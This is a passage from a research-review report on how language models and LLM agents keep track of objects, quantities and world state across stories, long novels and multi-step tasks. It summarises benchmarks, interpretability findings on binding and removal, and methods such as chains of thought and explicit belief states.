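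GPT-3 mostly repeated the boxes' original contents. GPT-3.5 did much better, and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. Its training data included a lot of computer code, which may have helped because a program's variables also change as it runs. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) found that training on code improved tracking in models with freely available weights.

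One variant of the task resembles the case of the letter that travels in a coat. An instruction to move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2 doesn't name any objects, so the model has to work out what was in Box 1. GPT-3.5's accuracy on this variant quickly fell towards random guessing as the number of operations increased. A smaller model that Kim and Schuster trained on the variant made almost all its mistakes on these instructions.

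Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, object that the boxes task is more like a puzzle than a story. They wrote short, natural-sounding narratives in which characters carry objects from place to place, and gave them to models and to 48 people. On open questions, the people's accuracy fell from 87% with one object in one place to 65% with three objects moving among three places. How recently the narrative had mentioned the object made no clear difference. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right. Even a model with 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, matched the people when the test only compared the probabilities it assigned to a right and a wrong place.

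The comparison favours the models, because people had at most 40 seconds to read each narrative before the question appeared, while a model has the whole text in its context. Still, the results show that following a few objects through a few sentences is no longer difficult for a large model.

### Harder changes and longer chains

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes into four levels, with examples that use a computer program's variables. It also introduces StateBench, a test with problems at each level. The story examples in the table were added for this report.

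| Kind of change | In a program | In a story | Gemini, Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value set once | x = 4, for good | Dorian has blue eyes | Good |
| A new value replaces the old one | x = 4, later x = 2 | Nora moves the letter from the desk to her pocket | Good |
| The new value depends on the old one | x = x + 5 | Two of the six bandits die | Much worse on longer sequences |
| Values pass between variables | x and y swap | Two travellers swap suitcases, and the text doesn't say what is in them | Much worse on longer sequences, near zero on the hardest |

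The second level is easier than the third because a new value makes the old one irrelevant. If Nora puts the letter in a drawer, a model that had lost track of it can track it correctly from then on. But when two bandits die, a model that had the wrong number of bandits will still have the wrong number afterwards. This may be one reason mismatched quantities were so common in the stories Wan and Chen tested.

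StateBench sequences can contain as many as 64,000 changes, so a near-zero score on its hardest problems is weak evidence of how a model would handle a story in which a suitcase changes hands four times. On other tests, mistakes appear after far fewer changes, at least in weaker models. *WMIP* (2026) gave models a series of updates to several quantities and asked for the final value of one of them. Accuracy was 52% when one update affected that quantity, 32% with two and 22% with three. The same models got single arithmetic steps right 85% of the time. If arithmetic were the only problem, they would have got two updates right about 72% of the time, so most of the errors must have another cause, such as applying an update to the wrong quantity. Most of the models were from the Granite, Llama and Falcon families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the length limit in all 140 of its answers on sequences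 of different lengths, so its scores there mean little.

A long series of changes usually also makes the described world more complicated, and that complexity could cause the difficulty. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) separated complexity from the number of changes by starting some problems from an already complicated state. Accuracy fell as the number of changes grew, and complexity alone did not account for the decline.

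A simple model of this decline assumes that each change has the same chance $p$ of going right and that no error ever corrects itself:

$$P(\text{correct after } n \text{ changes})=p^n$$

If a model tracks each change correctly with probability $p=0.99$, its chance of a correct answer is 90% after ten changes and 37% after a hundred. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use this kind of geometric decay in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* to summarise model performance on tasks of 5 to 50 steps. They also found that 14.5% of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning, so accuracy overstates how often a model tracked the state properly.

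### Questions about whole novels

Long novels are a harder test because the relevant sentences lie far apart and most of the text has nothing to do with the question. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tested models on pairs of claims about a novel, one true and one false. GPT-4o judged both correctly in 55.8% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing, while human readers found the task easy. Models did worse on speculative fiction with a lot of world-building, and better when a single sentence was enough to judge a claim.

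Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, asked seven models for the last known location of every character in each of 40 novels. They had no human answers to compare with, so they checked each model's answer for the whole book against its own chapter-by-chapter answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.17 on the shortest novels and 0.09 on the longest, and no model scored above 0.27 at any length. GPT-4.1's plot summaries scored about 0.8 at every length.

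The two scores aren't directly comparable, because two unrelated summaries score about 0.27 and two unrelated lists of locations score almost 0. A model could also call the same place "the parlour" in one answer and "Mrs Hale's house" in the other. But the difference is large enough to suggest that a model can follow a plot well and still give unstable answers about where the characters are.

*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 870 multiple-choice questions about 39 novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted questions, and paid readers who knew the books corrected or replaced them and checked the answers. The right answer to a question changes an average of 4.7 times over the course of the novel. Each model received a book in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and answered every question about it again after each piece. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate,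 at 76.7%, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.5%. Across all the models, accuracy averaged 65% on questions whose answers seldom changed and 53% on those whose answers changed often.

In a companion test with artificial texts, the models that Kim and colleagues examined most closely changed their answers at about 43% of the points where the right answer had stayed the same. So besides missing changes, a model can lose track of a fact that the text hasn't altered. Many story contradictions look like this to a reader.

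Many models were probably trained on these novels and might answer from what they learned about each book as a whole. Reading also differs from writing because an examiner can ask about any character at any time, while a writer who has lost track of a character can leave her out of the next scene.

### How a model links a thing to its place

To follow a change, a model first needs entity binding, an internal link between a thing and its property or place. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how Llama 3 70B makes and uses such links in very short stories. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. It answers in four steps.

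1. As it processes the story, it adds a mark to the vectors of each person, container and drink to show whether it came first or second. Carla is the second person, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup into the vector for "coffee", where coffee's own mark is too. The three are now bound together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the last token. Attention compares these with the marks in the story, finds the match at "coffee" and brings back the mark for "second drink".
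4. It uses that mark to find the same token again, and this time it brings back the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. A lookback needs two copies of a mark, one beside the information and one at the place where it will be needed. This suits a model that can't predict which facts later sentences will require, because it can label each fact once and fetch it only when needed.

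The best evidence for the separate steps comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. Prakash and colleagues used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the vector at the last token of this run into the run with beer and coffee. When they copied it in the late layers, the model answered "tea", so the vector already held the name of the drink. When they copied it in the middle layers, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At that stage the vector must have held something like "first drink", which is beer in the original story.

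The model uses a further lookback to keep track of who knows what. If the story doesn't say that Carla can see Bob, the right answer when asked what she believes is in the bottle is "unknown". If it says that she can observe him, later tokens look back to that sentence and fetch information about Bob, and the model answers "beer". These stories state who can see whom, whereas in a normal story a reader has to infer from Paul being upstairs packing that he missed the handover of the coat.

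Prakash and colleagues studied only stories about which the model answered questions correctly, and each container in those stories is filled just once. If Carla drank her coffee and then poured beer into the same cup, the cup would be linked to two drinks, and the model would need a way to determine that the first link no longer held.

### Gathering facts when a question arises

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B handle state changes in the boxes task. The task has three operations. PUT adds a new object to a box, REMOVE takes one out, and MOVE takes an object out of one box and adds it to another.

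A model might update a representation of all seven boxes as it processes the text, or it might collect the relevant information only when it reaches a question about a particular box. To find out which, Tang and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes on the vector for the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". The results here are for CodeLlama and count only objects that the text mentions.

| What the probe has to say | Accuracy | Guessing |
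|---|---|---|
| Which box, if any, the object is in | Below 0.3 | About 0.12 |
| Whether the object is in the box in question | About 0.9 | About 0.5 |

Other probes could detect which objects the text had mentioned, so the vector held some information about the whole scene, but not which box each object was in. Tang and colleagues also probed the tokens in each operation and could not read the updated contents of the affected boxes there either.

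Once it reaches the question, the model appears to collect the relevant facts in parallel and combine them at the end. If it instead applied the changes one by one, with one change per layer or group of layers, the earlier contents of the box should be easiest to read in earlier layers, but Tang and colleagues found no such order. A story has no explicit question, so the model may combine the facts about the letter only when it is about to mention the letter in the next sentence.

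A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a linear probe can read only what the model stores in a simple form. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, shows how much difference the reading method can make. Liu gave Qwen 2.5 7B simple stories about four people, three objects and six rooms. A linear probe on the vector at the end of each sentence located the objects correctly 42% of the time. Liu then trained a more elaborate decoder, which reads who is where and who holds what, and decides after every sentence whether either has changed. A fixed rule does the rest:

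$$\text{place of object}_t=\begin{cases}\text{place of its holder}_t & \text{if someone holds it}\\[2pt]\text{place of object}_{t-1} & \text{if nobody does}\end{cases}$$

With this decoder, accuracy rose to 98.1%, or 97.3% in a version that used only the sentences so far. The decoder keeps the previous state and applies the rule that objects travel with their holders, so this result need not contradict Tang and colleagues. A similar decoder with no link between sentences located the people themselves correctly only 51% of the time. The model's vectors therefore seem to contain a good description of each event, which Liu's decoder combines into a running world state. This fits the idea that the model stores events and puts them together later.

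### How a model removes an object

Tang and colleagues found that PUT works much like binding in a story where nothing changes. The model attaches the new object to the box's number and later retrieves the object by its position in the text. REMOVE is harder to study because it has to make the model leave a word out.

They first compared how highly the model ranked an object as the next word with and without a sentence that removed it. The object ranked lower with the sentence, as it should, but it also ranked lower when the sentence was about a different box from the one in the question. This suggested that the model was suppressing the object everywhere.

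Probes then found a "remove tag" in two places, at the word for the object and at the number of the box. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag at the object's word, the model went back to naming the object. Erasing it at the box number changed nothing. In effect, the tag marks the jar as gone, when it should mark it as no longer in Box 2. MOVE uses the same tag for the object's departure and adds a link to the box it enters.

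This shortcut never fails in the original boxes task, where each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues therefore designed three situations in which it should fail, with 300 examples of each.

| Situation | Example | Wrongly removed, CodeLlama 13B | Wrongly removed, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't hold the object | The hat is in Box 3. Remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
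| The same kind of object in two boxes | There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| An object that comes back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

All three predictions held for CodeLlama, which is good evidence that Tang and colleagues had found the right mechanism. The first situation is a poor test of state tracking, though, because a person might also drop the hat, assuming that whoever gave the instruction had mixed up the box numbers. A mistake in the second situation can't be explained that way. A story in which Nora burns one of two letters would pose the same problem.

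Llama 3.1 70B almost never failed on the third, so it must somehow take the order of events into account. Tang and colleagues also report signs of a removal signal tied to the specific box, but it is usually too weak to override the general one. In CodeLlama, the signal at the box number also fades as the list of operations grows, while the cruder signal at the object's word stays almost constant.

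Erasing the remove tag restored the object in 66% of CodeLlama's failures in the first situation, 73% in the second and 24% in the third. The last figure is low because the model also has to work out that the peach returned after it left, and erasing the tag doesn't help with that. Tang and colleagues erased the tag only where they knew the model had gone wrong. The repair can't be left on all the time, because the tag is correct whenever an object really has gone.

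These models all date from 2024 or earlier, as do the ones Prakash and colleagues studied. They also had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. The developers of the strongest current models don't release the weights, so outside researchers can't examine the inner workings of those models, and nobody has shown whether they use the same shortcuts.

### Combining changes across layers

Transformers can learn to follow changes more systematically. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models to follow rearrangements, usually starting with models that had already learned from ordinary text. Suppose that five suitcases stand in a row:

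| | Order |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap the first and fourth | D B C A E |
| Move the third to the end | D B A E C |

Together, the two instructions move the first suitcase to third place, the third to fifth, the fourth to first and the fifth to fourth. A model can work out this combined instruction without knowing which suitcases are in the row. It can do the same for the next two instructions, then combine the two results.

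Li, Guo and Andreas found that their models learned to do roughly this. Each round of combining doubles the number of changes covered, so three rounds are enough for eight changes and seven for a hundred. A probe could read the final order of longer sequences from deeper layers. Some models used a variant that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. These models usually did worse on long sequences. Neither kind of model processed the changes one at a time, and both failed abruptly on sequences much longer than those in their training.

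Tang and colleagues think their models behaved differently because the boxes task names its objects, so a model can often just look them up. The training probably matters too, since Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to give the correct order after every rearrangement in a million sequences, while ordinary text rarely rewards a model for knowing where everything is after each sentence. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same method for situations described in ordinary language.

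### The limit on long chains

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next token, however well it learns to combine changes.

Some problems don't need many steps. A thousand presses of a switch leave a lamp as it started, because a thousand is even. The order of the presses makes no difference, so a model can count them all at once. Similar shortcuts exist for tracking three suitcases as they are rearranged. With five suitcases, no known shortcut avoids having to follow the instructions in order.

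As Li, Guo and Andreas explain, tracking five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is as hard as any problem in a class that computer scientists call NC¹. In general, the number of successive steps these problems need grows with the length of the input. A transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class within NC¹ for which a fixed number of steps is enough. William Merrill and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that if the two classes differ, as researchers generally assume, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five suitcases through sequences of every length.

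However, the required depth grows very slowly with the number of changes. If each layer did one round of combining, 20 layers could handle a million rearrangements, and Llama 3 70B has 80 layers. A letter in a novel might change hands a few dozen times. A model that combined changes efficiently would never reach the depth limit in a story, so the limit can't be why a model loses track of the letter.

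In practice, tracking is harder when one fact depends on a chain of others, as when the letter is in a coat, the coat is in a trunk and someone loads the trunk onto a train. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) lengthened such chains in the boxes task by using more operations and never naming the objects that move, which makes the task harder for a standard transformer. Some newer designs add a memory that the model updates at every token. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, one such design can in theory follow any sequence of changes among a limited number of states. When models were trained directly on StateBench in the same study, those with such a memory handled much longer sequences than transformers did.

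### Writing the intermediate states down

A transformer can also get around the limit by writing out a chain of thought. After the first rearrangement, the model can write "D B C A E". It then needs only that line and the next instruction to work out the second rearrangement. The model goes through all its layers again for each token it writes, so the number of successive steps it can carry out grows with the length of the chain of thought.

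Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, measured the effect in three simple tasks. In one, three people stand in a line and swap places, and the model has to say whether one person is to the left or right of another. Guessing gives about 0.5. After ten swaps, the accuracies were:

| Model | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
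|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.96 |

GPT-4o already did well without a chain of thought, and GPT-3.5 didn't benefit from one. A chain of thought lets a model take more steps, but the model still has to get each step right.

Kim and colleagues found that reasoning before answering also helped newer models. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on their artificial texts from 43% to 60%. It made the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash much less likely to miss a change altogether, but slightly more likely to lose a fact it had earlier got right. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing the steps out helps partly because the model has less text to search at each step, so the signals that mark a removal have less time to fade.

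Chapra and colleagues, however, found that models got no further when instructed to write out the full state at every step. *EnvSimBench* (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to simulate a software environment and report its state after an action. With reasoning switched on, they were right 99% to 100% of the time when the action changed nothing, but 19% to 25% when it changed something.

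Most of these tests make clear what kind of fact the model will have to report, but a model planning a scene has to predict which facts will matter later. Its chain of thought may list everyone in the room but leave out who is wearing the grey coat.

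## How agents lose track of the world in long tasks

An agent's context fills up with its own commands and their results, and after enough steps much of that text describes an earlier state of the world. In *From Trace to Fix*, Huang and Lim (2026) describe an agent that had to recover six missing database records that survived only in a log file. The agent opened the database with an ordinary command, which deleted the log without reporting an error. A few steps later the agent tried to back up the log, but it was already gone. The agent rebuilt the log, ran the same command and deleted it again. By step 95 it had written down the cause, but it ran out of time soon afterwards.

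Only the agent's later mistake, deleting the rebuilt log, could be state drift. By then the agent had information that the file had disappeared once, whereas no message had mentioned the deletion when it tried to make its backup.

### Drift and similar failures

Fan and colleagues define state drift as occurring only when the correct information is in the agent's context. The table applies this definition to the earlier example of an agent that saved a report in a folder called Drafts, which was later renamed Archive.

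| Failure | What the context contains | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | Nothing about the new name, because the memory system did not fetch the note | Looks in Drafts |
| Unannounced change | Nothing about the new name, because a colleague changed it overnight | Looks in Drafts |
| State drift | The agent's own command to rename the folder | Looks in Drafts |
| Reasoning failure | The agent's own command to rename the folder | Opens the report in Archive but miscounts its pages |

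In three of these cases the agent does the same thing, but the remedies differ. A better search fixes a retrieval failure but not drift. After an unannounced change, even an agent that uses its context perfectly will fail unless it looks at the environment again.

In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) measured how unannounced changes affect agents' performance. Their agents repeated 700 tasks over six sessions, and the researchers altered the databases without notice after the third. For example, a phone number might now belong to someone else, so an agent relying on its notes would pay a stranger. Agents that reused their notes scored 83.4% when nothing had changed and 18.4% after a change. Agents with no memory, which solved every task from scratch, scored 68.9% after a change. The best simple remedy was to store the facts behind each answer and look them up again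 before reusing it. Agents that did this scored 70.6%, and their cost per success was about a quarter lower than that of agents with no memory.

### How researchers label drift

Fan and colleagues had an LLM judge sort each failure by asking a fixed series of questions and stopping at the first "yes":

1. Was the needed fact missing from the context? (Retrieval failure)
2. Was the correct answer itself unclear? (Faulty question)
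3. Did the response fail to address what the task asked for? (Comprehension failure)
4. Was the answer right but in the wrong format? (Format error)
5. Did the agent invent an answer when it should have said that it didn't know? (Failed abstention)
6. Did the response give the current value and then make a mistake with it? (Reasoning failure)

A failure counted as drift only if none of the six questions ruled it out and the response matched an old or incomplete version of something in the context. The judge then looked for another explanation for each case of drift, and this second pass removed between 32% and 47% of the cases.

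The procedure is strict, but question 6 can still let through reasoning failures that look like drift. A model may use the current value, make a mistake and write down only a wrong answer that happens to match an old value.

### How often drift occurs

The clearest figures come from a version of LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, in which the prompt contains every fact the model needs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions. A DeepSeek judge labelled 23 of these failures as drift, and GPT-4o labelled 20. Fan and colleagues counted only the 16 that both judges labelled as drift, which make up 44% of the failures but only 5% of all the questions.

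| Test | Failures examined | Drift | Most common other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 200 | 63.5% | Retrieval, 22.5% |
| Search | 200 | 38.5% | Retrieval, 25.5% |
| Travel planning | 200 | 19.0% | Comprehension, 46.5% |
| LongMemEval, all facts supplied | 36 | 44.4% | Failed abstention, 27.8% |

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. The DeepSeek judge and GPT-4o agreed on whether a LongMemEval failure was drift in 69% of cases, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Two people also labelled 12 cases, half of which the judges had disagreed on. The judge had labelled six of the 12 as drift, while one person labelled one as drift and the other labelled three. Fan and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper limits.

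In one of the clearest examples, a user mentions in passing a small fish tank that she set up for a friend's child. She later describes a second tank, then talks at length about a third. When she asks how many tanks she has, including the one for the child, the model answers two. Nothing had replaced the first tank, so the model left out a fact rather than using an outdated one.

Cases like this may be common. Drift accounted for 10 of the 14 failures on questions that combined several conversations, compared with two of the eight failures on questions about an updated fact. The sample is very small, but it suggests that a model can have a high drift rate without being bad at applying updates.

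Extra reasoning didn't solve the problem either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 42 of 50 such questions correctly without a chain of thought and 38 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. It answered the fish-tank question correctly only without a chain of thought.

To control the cause of the errors, Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench, a set of 234 artificial conversations. In each one, a shortcut such as trusting the value mentioned most often leads to a wrong answer. With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the right answer to 15% of the questions and the shortcut's answer to 64%. Its accuracy was only 13% on the shorter conversations, which run to about 3,000 tokens, so drift doesn't require a long context. But the conversations were designed to cause these errors, so the results don't measure how often drift occurs in ordinary work.

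### Failures in business software

In a test closer to ordinary work, most failures took a different form. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a simulated office in which agents change bookings, pay refunds and update insurance claims. Each model attempted each of the 507 tasks 20 times, and software then checked whether the databases had ended up in the right state. The table shows each type of failure as a share of the total.

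| Main sign of failure | Average of 14 models | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | o3-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-usage error | 79.9% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 67.4% |
| Wrong state update | 10.3% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 27.8% |
| Incomplete response to the user | 7.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| No change made | 2.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.9% |

A wrong state update is a change to a database that goes through but leaves it in the wrong state, for instance because the agent altered the wrong customer's record. Wrong updates account for less than 1% of all attempts by Claude Opus 5, which failed about a third of the time, and about 22% of all attempts by the older o3-pro, which failed four times in five.

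These results count against the idea that agents fail mainly because they lose track of the world, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. The tool-usage category includes agents that carried on as if a failed action had worked, even though the error message was in their context. That fits the definition of state drift. A wrong update, on the other hand, may come from misreading the company's refund policy rather than from drift. Li, Ko and colleagues assigned the types by fixed rules from visible signs in each run, and they warn that the types are not causes. We can't tell from their figures how much drift the tool-usage category contains.

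### Small errors over many steps

Even a reliable agent will eventually make a mistake if the task is long enough. As with a long chain of changes, an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ has a chance of $p^H$ of getting through $H$ steps without an error. Setting this equal to a target success rate $s$ and solving for $H$ gives

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use to estimate the longest task a model can complete.

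| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at a 90% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long. This is why Sinha and colleagues think that short tests understate progress. However, an agent in the table that can complete 69 steps half the time can complete only about 10 if it has to succeed nine times out of ten.

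The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Real agents do correct errors, especially when a command fails and returns a message. The Thinkingbox results also suggest that failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. If every task had the same chance of success, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. This points to difficulties in those particular tasks more than to occasional slips.

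### Keeping a running total

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the correct answer is 12 after "apple" and 7 after "chair".

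All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first word. Yet within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give roughly the same result, but Qwen3-32B started well above that.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell as the task went on, so carrying old mistakes forward doesn't fully explain the decline.

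They then tested the parts of the task separately. The models stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly fell, and it fell faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from managing the state. The models could do each operation but became unreliable when they had to keep a value up to date while doing something else.

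### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations turned out to be partly right. Even when every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfect with a correct history. But accuracy fell in both large and small models as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

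This probably happens because the model continues the pattern in its context, and another wrong sum fits a list full of wrong sums. The experiment is good evidence that earlier errors help cause later ones, since the researchers changed the earlier errors directly and kept the length the same.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. They were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Their chains of thought did not refer back to their earlier answers, which would explain why errors in those answers did no harm. Training that rewards correct results may also weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. Asking models that had not been trained to reason to think step by step did not stop self-conditioning, and asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results.

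Deleting old turns from the context also helped. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total, but in most tasks it may still need information from much earlier.

Reasoning also increased how many numbers a model could add in one response. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in every 10,000 steps.

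It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters outside the laboratory. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' descriptions of failed runs and looked for a similar pattern, in which agents repeated earlier mistakes until the task failed. They estimated that it occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation). These estimates don't show that the earlier errors caused the later ones, because an agent can also repeat a mistake when it doesn't know a better method.

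Small errors in an agent's picture of its environment may not always compound over a long task. Yi and Song (2027), in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, found no steady growth in a related measure, the difference between a model's forecasts when it works with different harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model's commands and controls what the model sees of the results. The same model worked on the same coding tasks with each harness and forecast what would happen over as many as 20 further steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts differed by an average of 0.41 after one step and 0.45 after 20, with rises and falls in between.

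This is weak evidence that agents keep track of the world. The forecasts were imaginary, and Yi and Song compared them with each other rather than with real outcomes, so two forecasts could agree perfectly and both be wrong. The score also couldn't rise much, because nearly three quarters of it after one step came from disagreements about the next action and the task's constraints, which were already at or near their maximum. Disagreement about numerical forecasts was further from its maximum, and it rose from 0.04 to 0.13.

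### Explicit belief states

If agents fail because they have to reconstruct the world from a long history, it should help to give them a description of the current world instead. Decision theory has a standard form for such a description, called a belief state:

$$b_t(s)=P(s_t=s\mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done up to step $t$, and $b_t(s)$ is the probability that the world is now in state $s$. An agent that knows these probabilities can choose its next action without rereading the history. A language model can't list every possible state of an office or a kitchen, so researchers have it write a limited set of statements instead.

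*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two copies of a small model. After each step, one copy updates a list of statements about the world and labels each with one of seven degrees of certainty, from "confirmed" to "unknown". The other uses the goal, the list and the latest observation to choose an action. Singh and colleagues trained both copies on one text adventure game and tested them on that game and two others.

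| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent that sees the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Seven labels, but no joint training of the belief model | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summary instead of labelled statements | 39.4% | 45.3% |

The gains over the full-history agent were 14.5 and 5.3 percentage points. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B gained 2.85 points. The large gap between Agent-BRACE and a plain summary overstates the value of the labels, because the model that wrote the summaries did not receive the same training. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, in which labelled statements were about 12 points better.

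The labels were not very accurate. Singh and colleagues scored them with the Brier score, which measures the error of probability estimates, so lower is better. The score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 steps, but always answering 50% would score 0.25. Part of the error may come from the scoring method, which treats "unknown" as a probability of zero. Still, an agent can apparently benefit from a belief state with poor probabilities, perhaps because it records where things are and what the agent has yet to find out.

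These models are tiny by current standards. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on much stronger models in *Beyond Memory*, without extra training. Their system, Progression of States, keeps a list of objects, their conditions and relations, and what the agent still has to learn or do. Before the agent acts on an updated list, another call to the model checks it for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed. The system also checks whether the agent keeps acting without making progress, like the one that kept deleting its database log.

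| Test and model | Full history | Without the consistency check | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7% | 73.9% | 88.8% |
| ALFWorld, Kimi K3 | 81.3% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-5.3 | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| LOCA-Bench, Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6% | 44.6% | 56.4% |
| LOCA-Bench, Kimi K3 | 69.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% |
| LOCA-Bench, GLM-5.3 | 62.9% | 62.7% | 70.9% |

The complete system beat every alternative that Luo and colleagues tried, on these tests and on two others about diagnosing software faults and illnesses. But on LOCA-Bench, whose tasks can include up to 256,000 tokens of description, the system without its consistency check was no better overall than giving the agent its full history. An explicit list can also contain errors, and the agent relies on it at every step. Keeping such a list for a story carries the same risk.

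On the software faults, accuracy for Qwen3.7-Plus rose from 24.3% to 38.8%, but the tokens used per case also rose, from 356,000 to 1.8 million. Some of the gain may come from the additional computation.

Fan and colleagues controlled for this in an experiment where a model wrote notes on a conversation before answering a question. In one version, it took general notes. In the other, it listed the successive values of each relevant fact, worked out which one was current, and recalculated anything that depended on it. The model was given the same text and the same 250-word limit in both versions. Using results from a simple keyword search, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 48% on StateMemBench questions with general notes and 70% with the list of values.

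That 22-point difference is the best evidence here that tracking the state explicitly helps by itself. But Fan and colleagues wrote the instructions to counter the kinds of errors StateMemBench tests for. On LongMemEval, the same comparison gave 40% and 42%. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did improve there, from 17% to 37%, so a stronger model may need the structure less on tests that aren't designed to provoke these errors.

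## Interactive stories, where the narrator is also an agent

In a tabletop role-playing game such as Dungeons & Dragons, a game master describes the world and the players decide what their characters try to do. A language model can be the game master, a job somewhere between writing a story and working as an agent. As in a story, whatever the narrator says becomes true, and no error message appears when it contradicts an earlier passage. But the players can also change the world between passages, as others can in an agent's environment. A player may burn a letter that the plot depends on, or ignore it and walk to another town.

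A game master has to keep the story coherent and let the players' choices affect it. In *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced players tried an automated game master. Eight found the story coherent or fairly coherent, but six felt that their choices had little or no effect on it.

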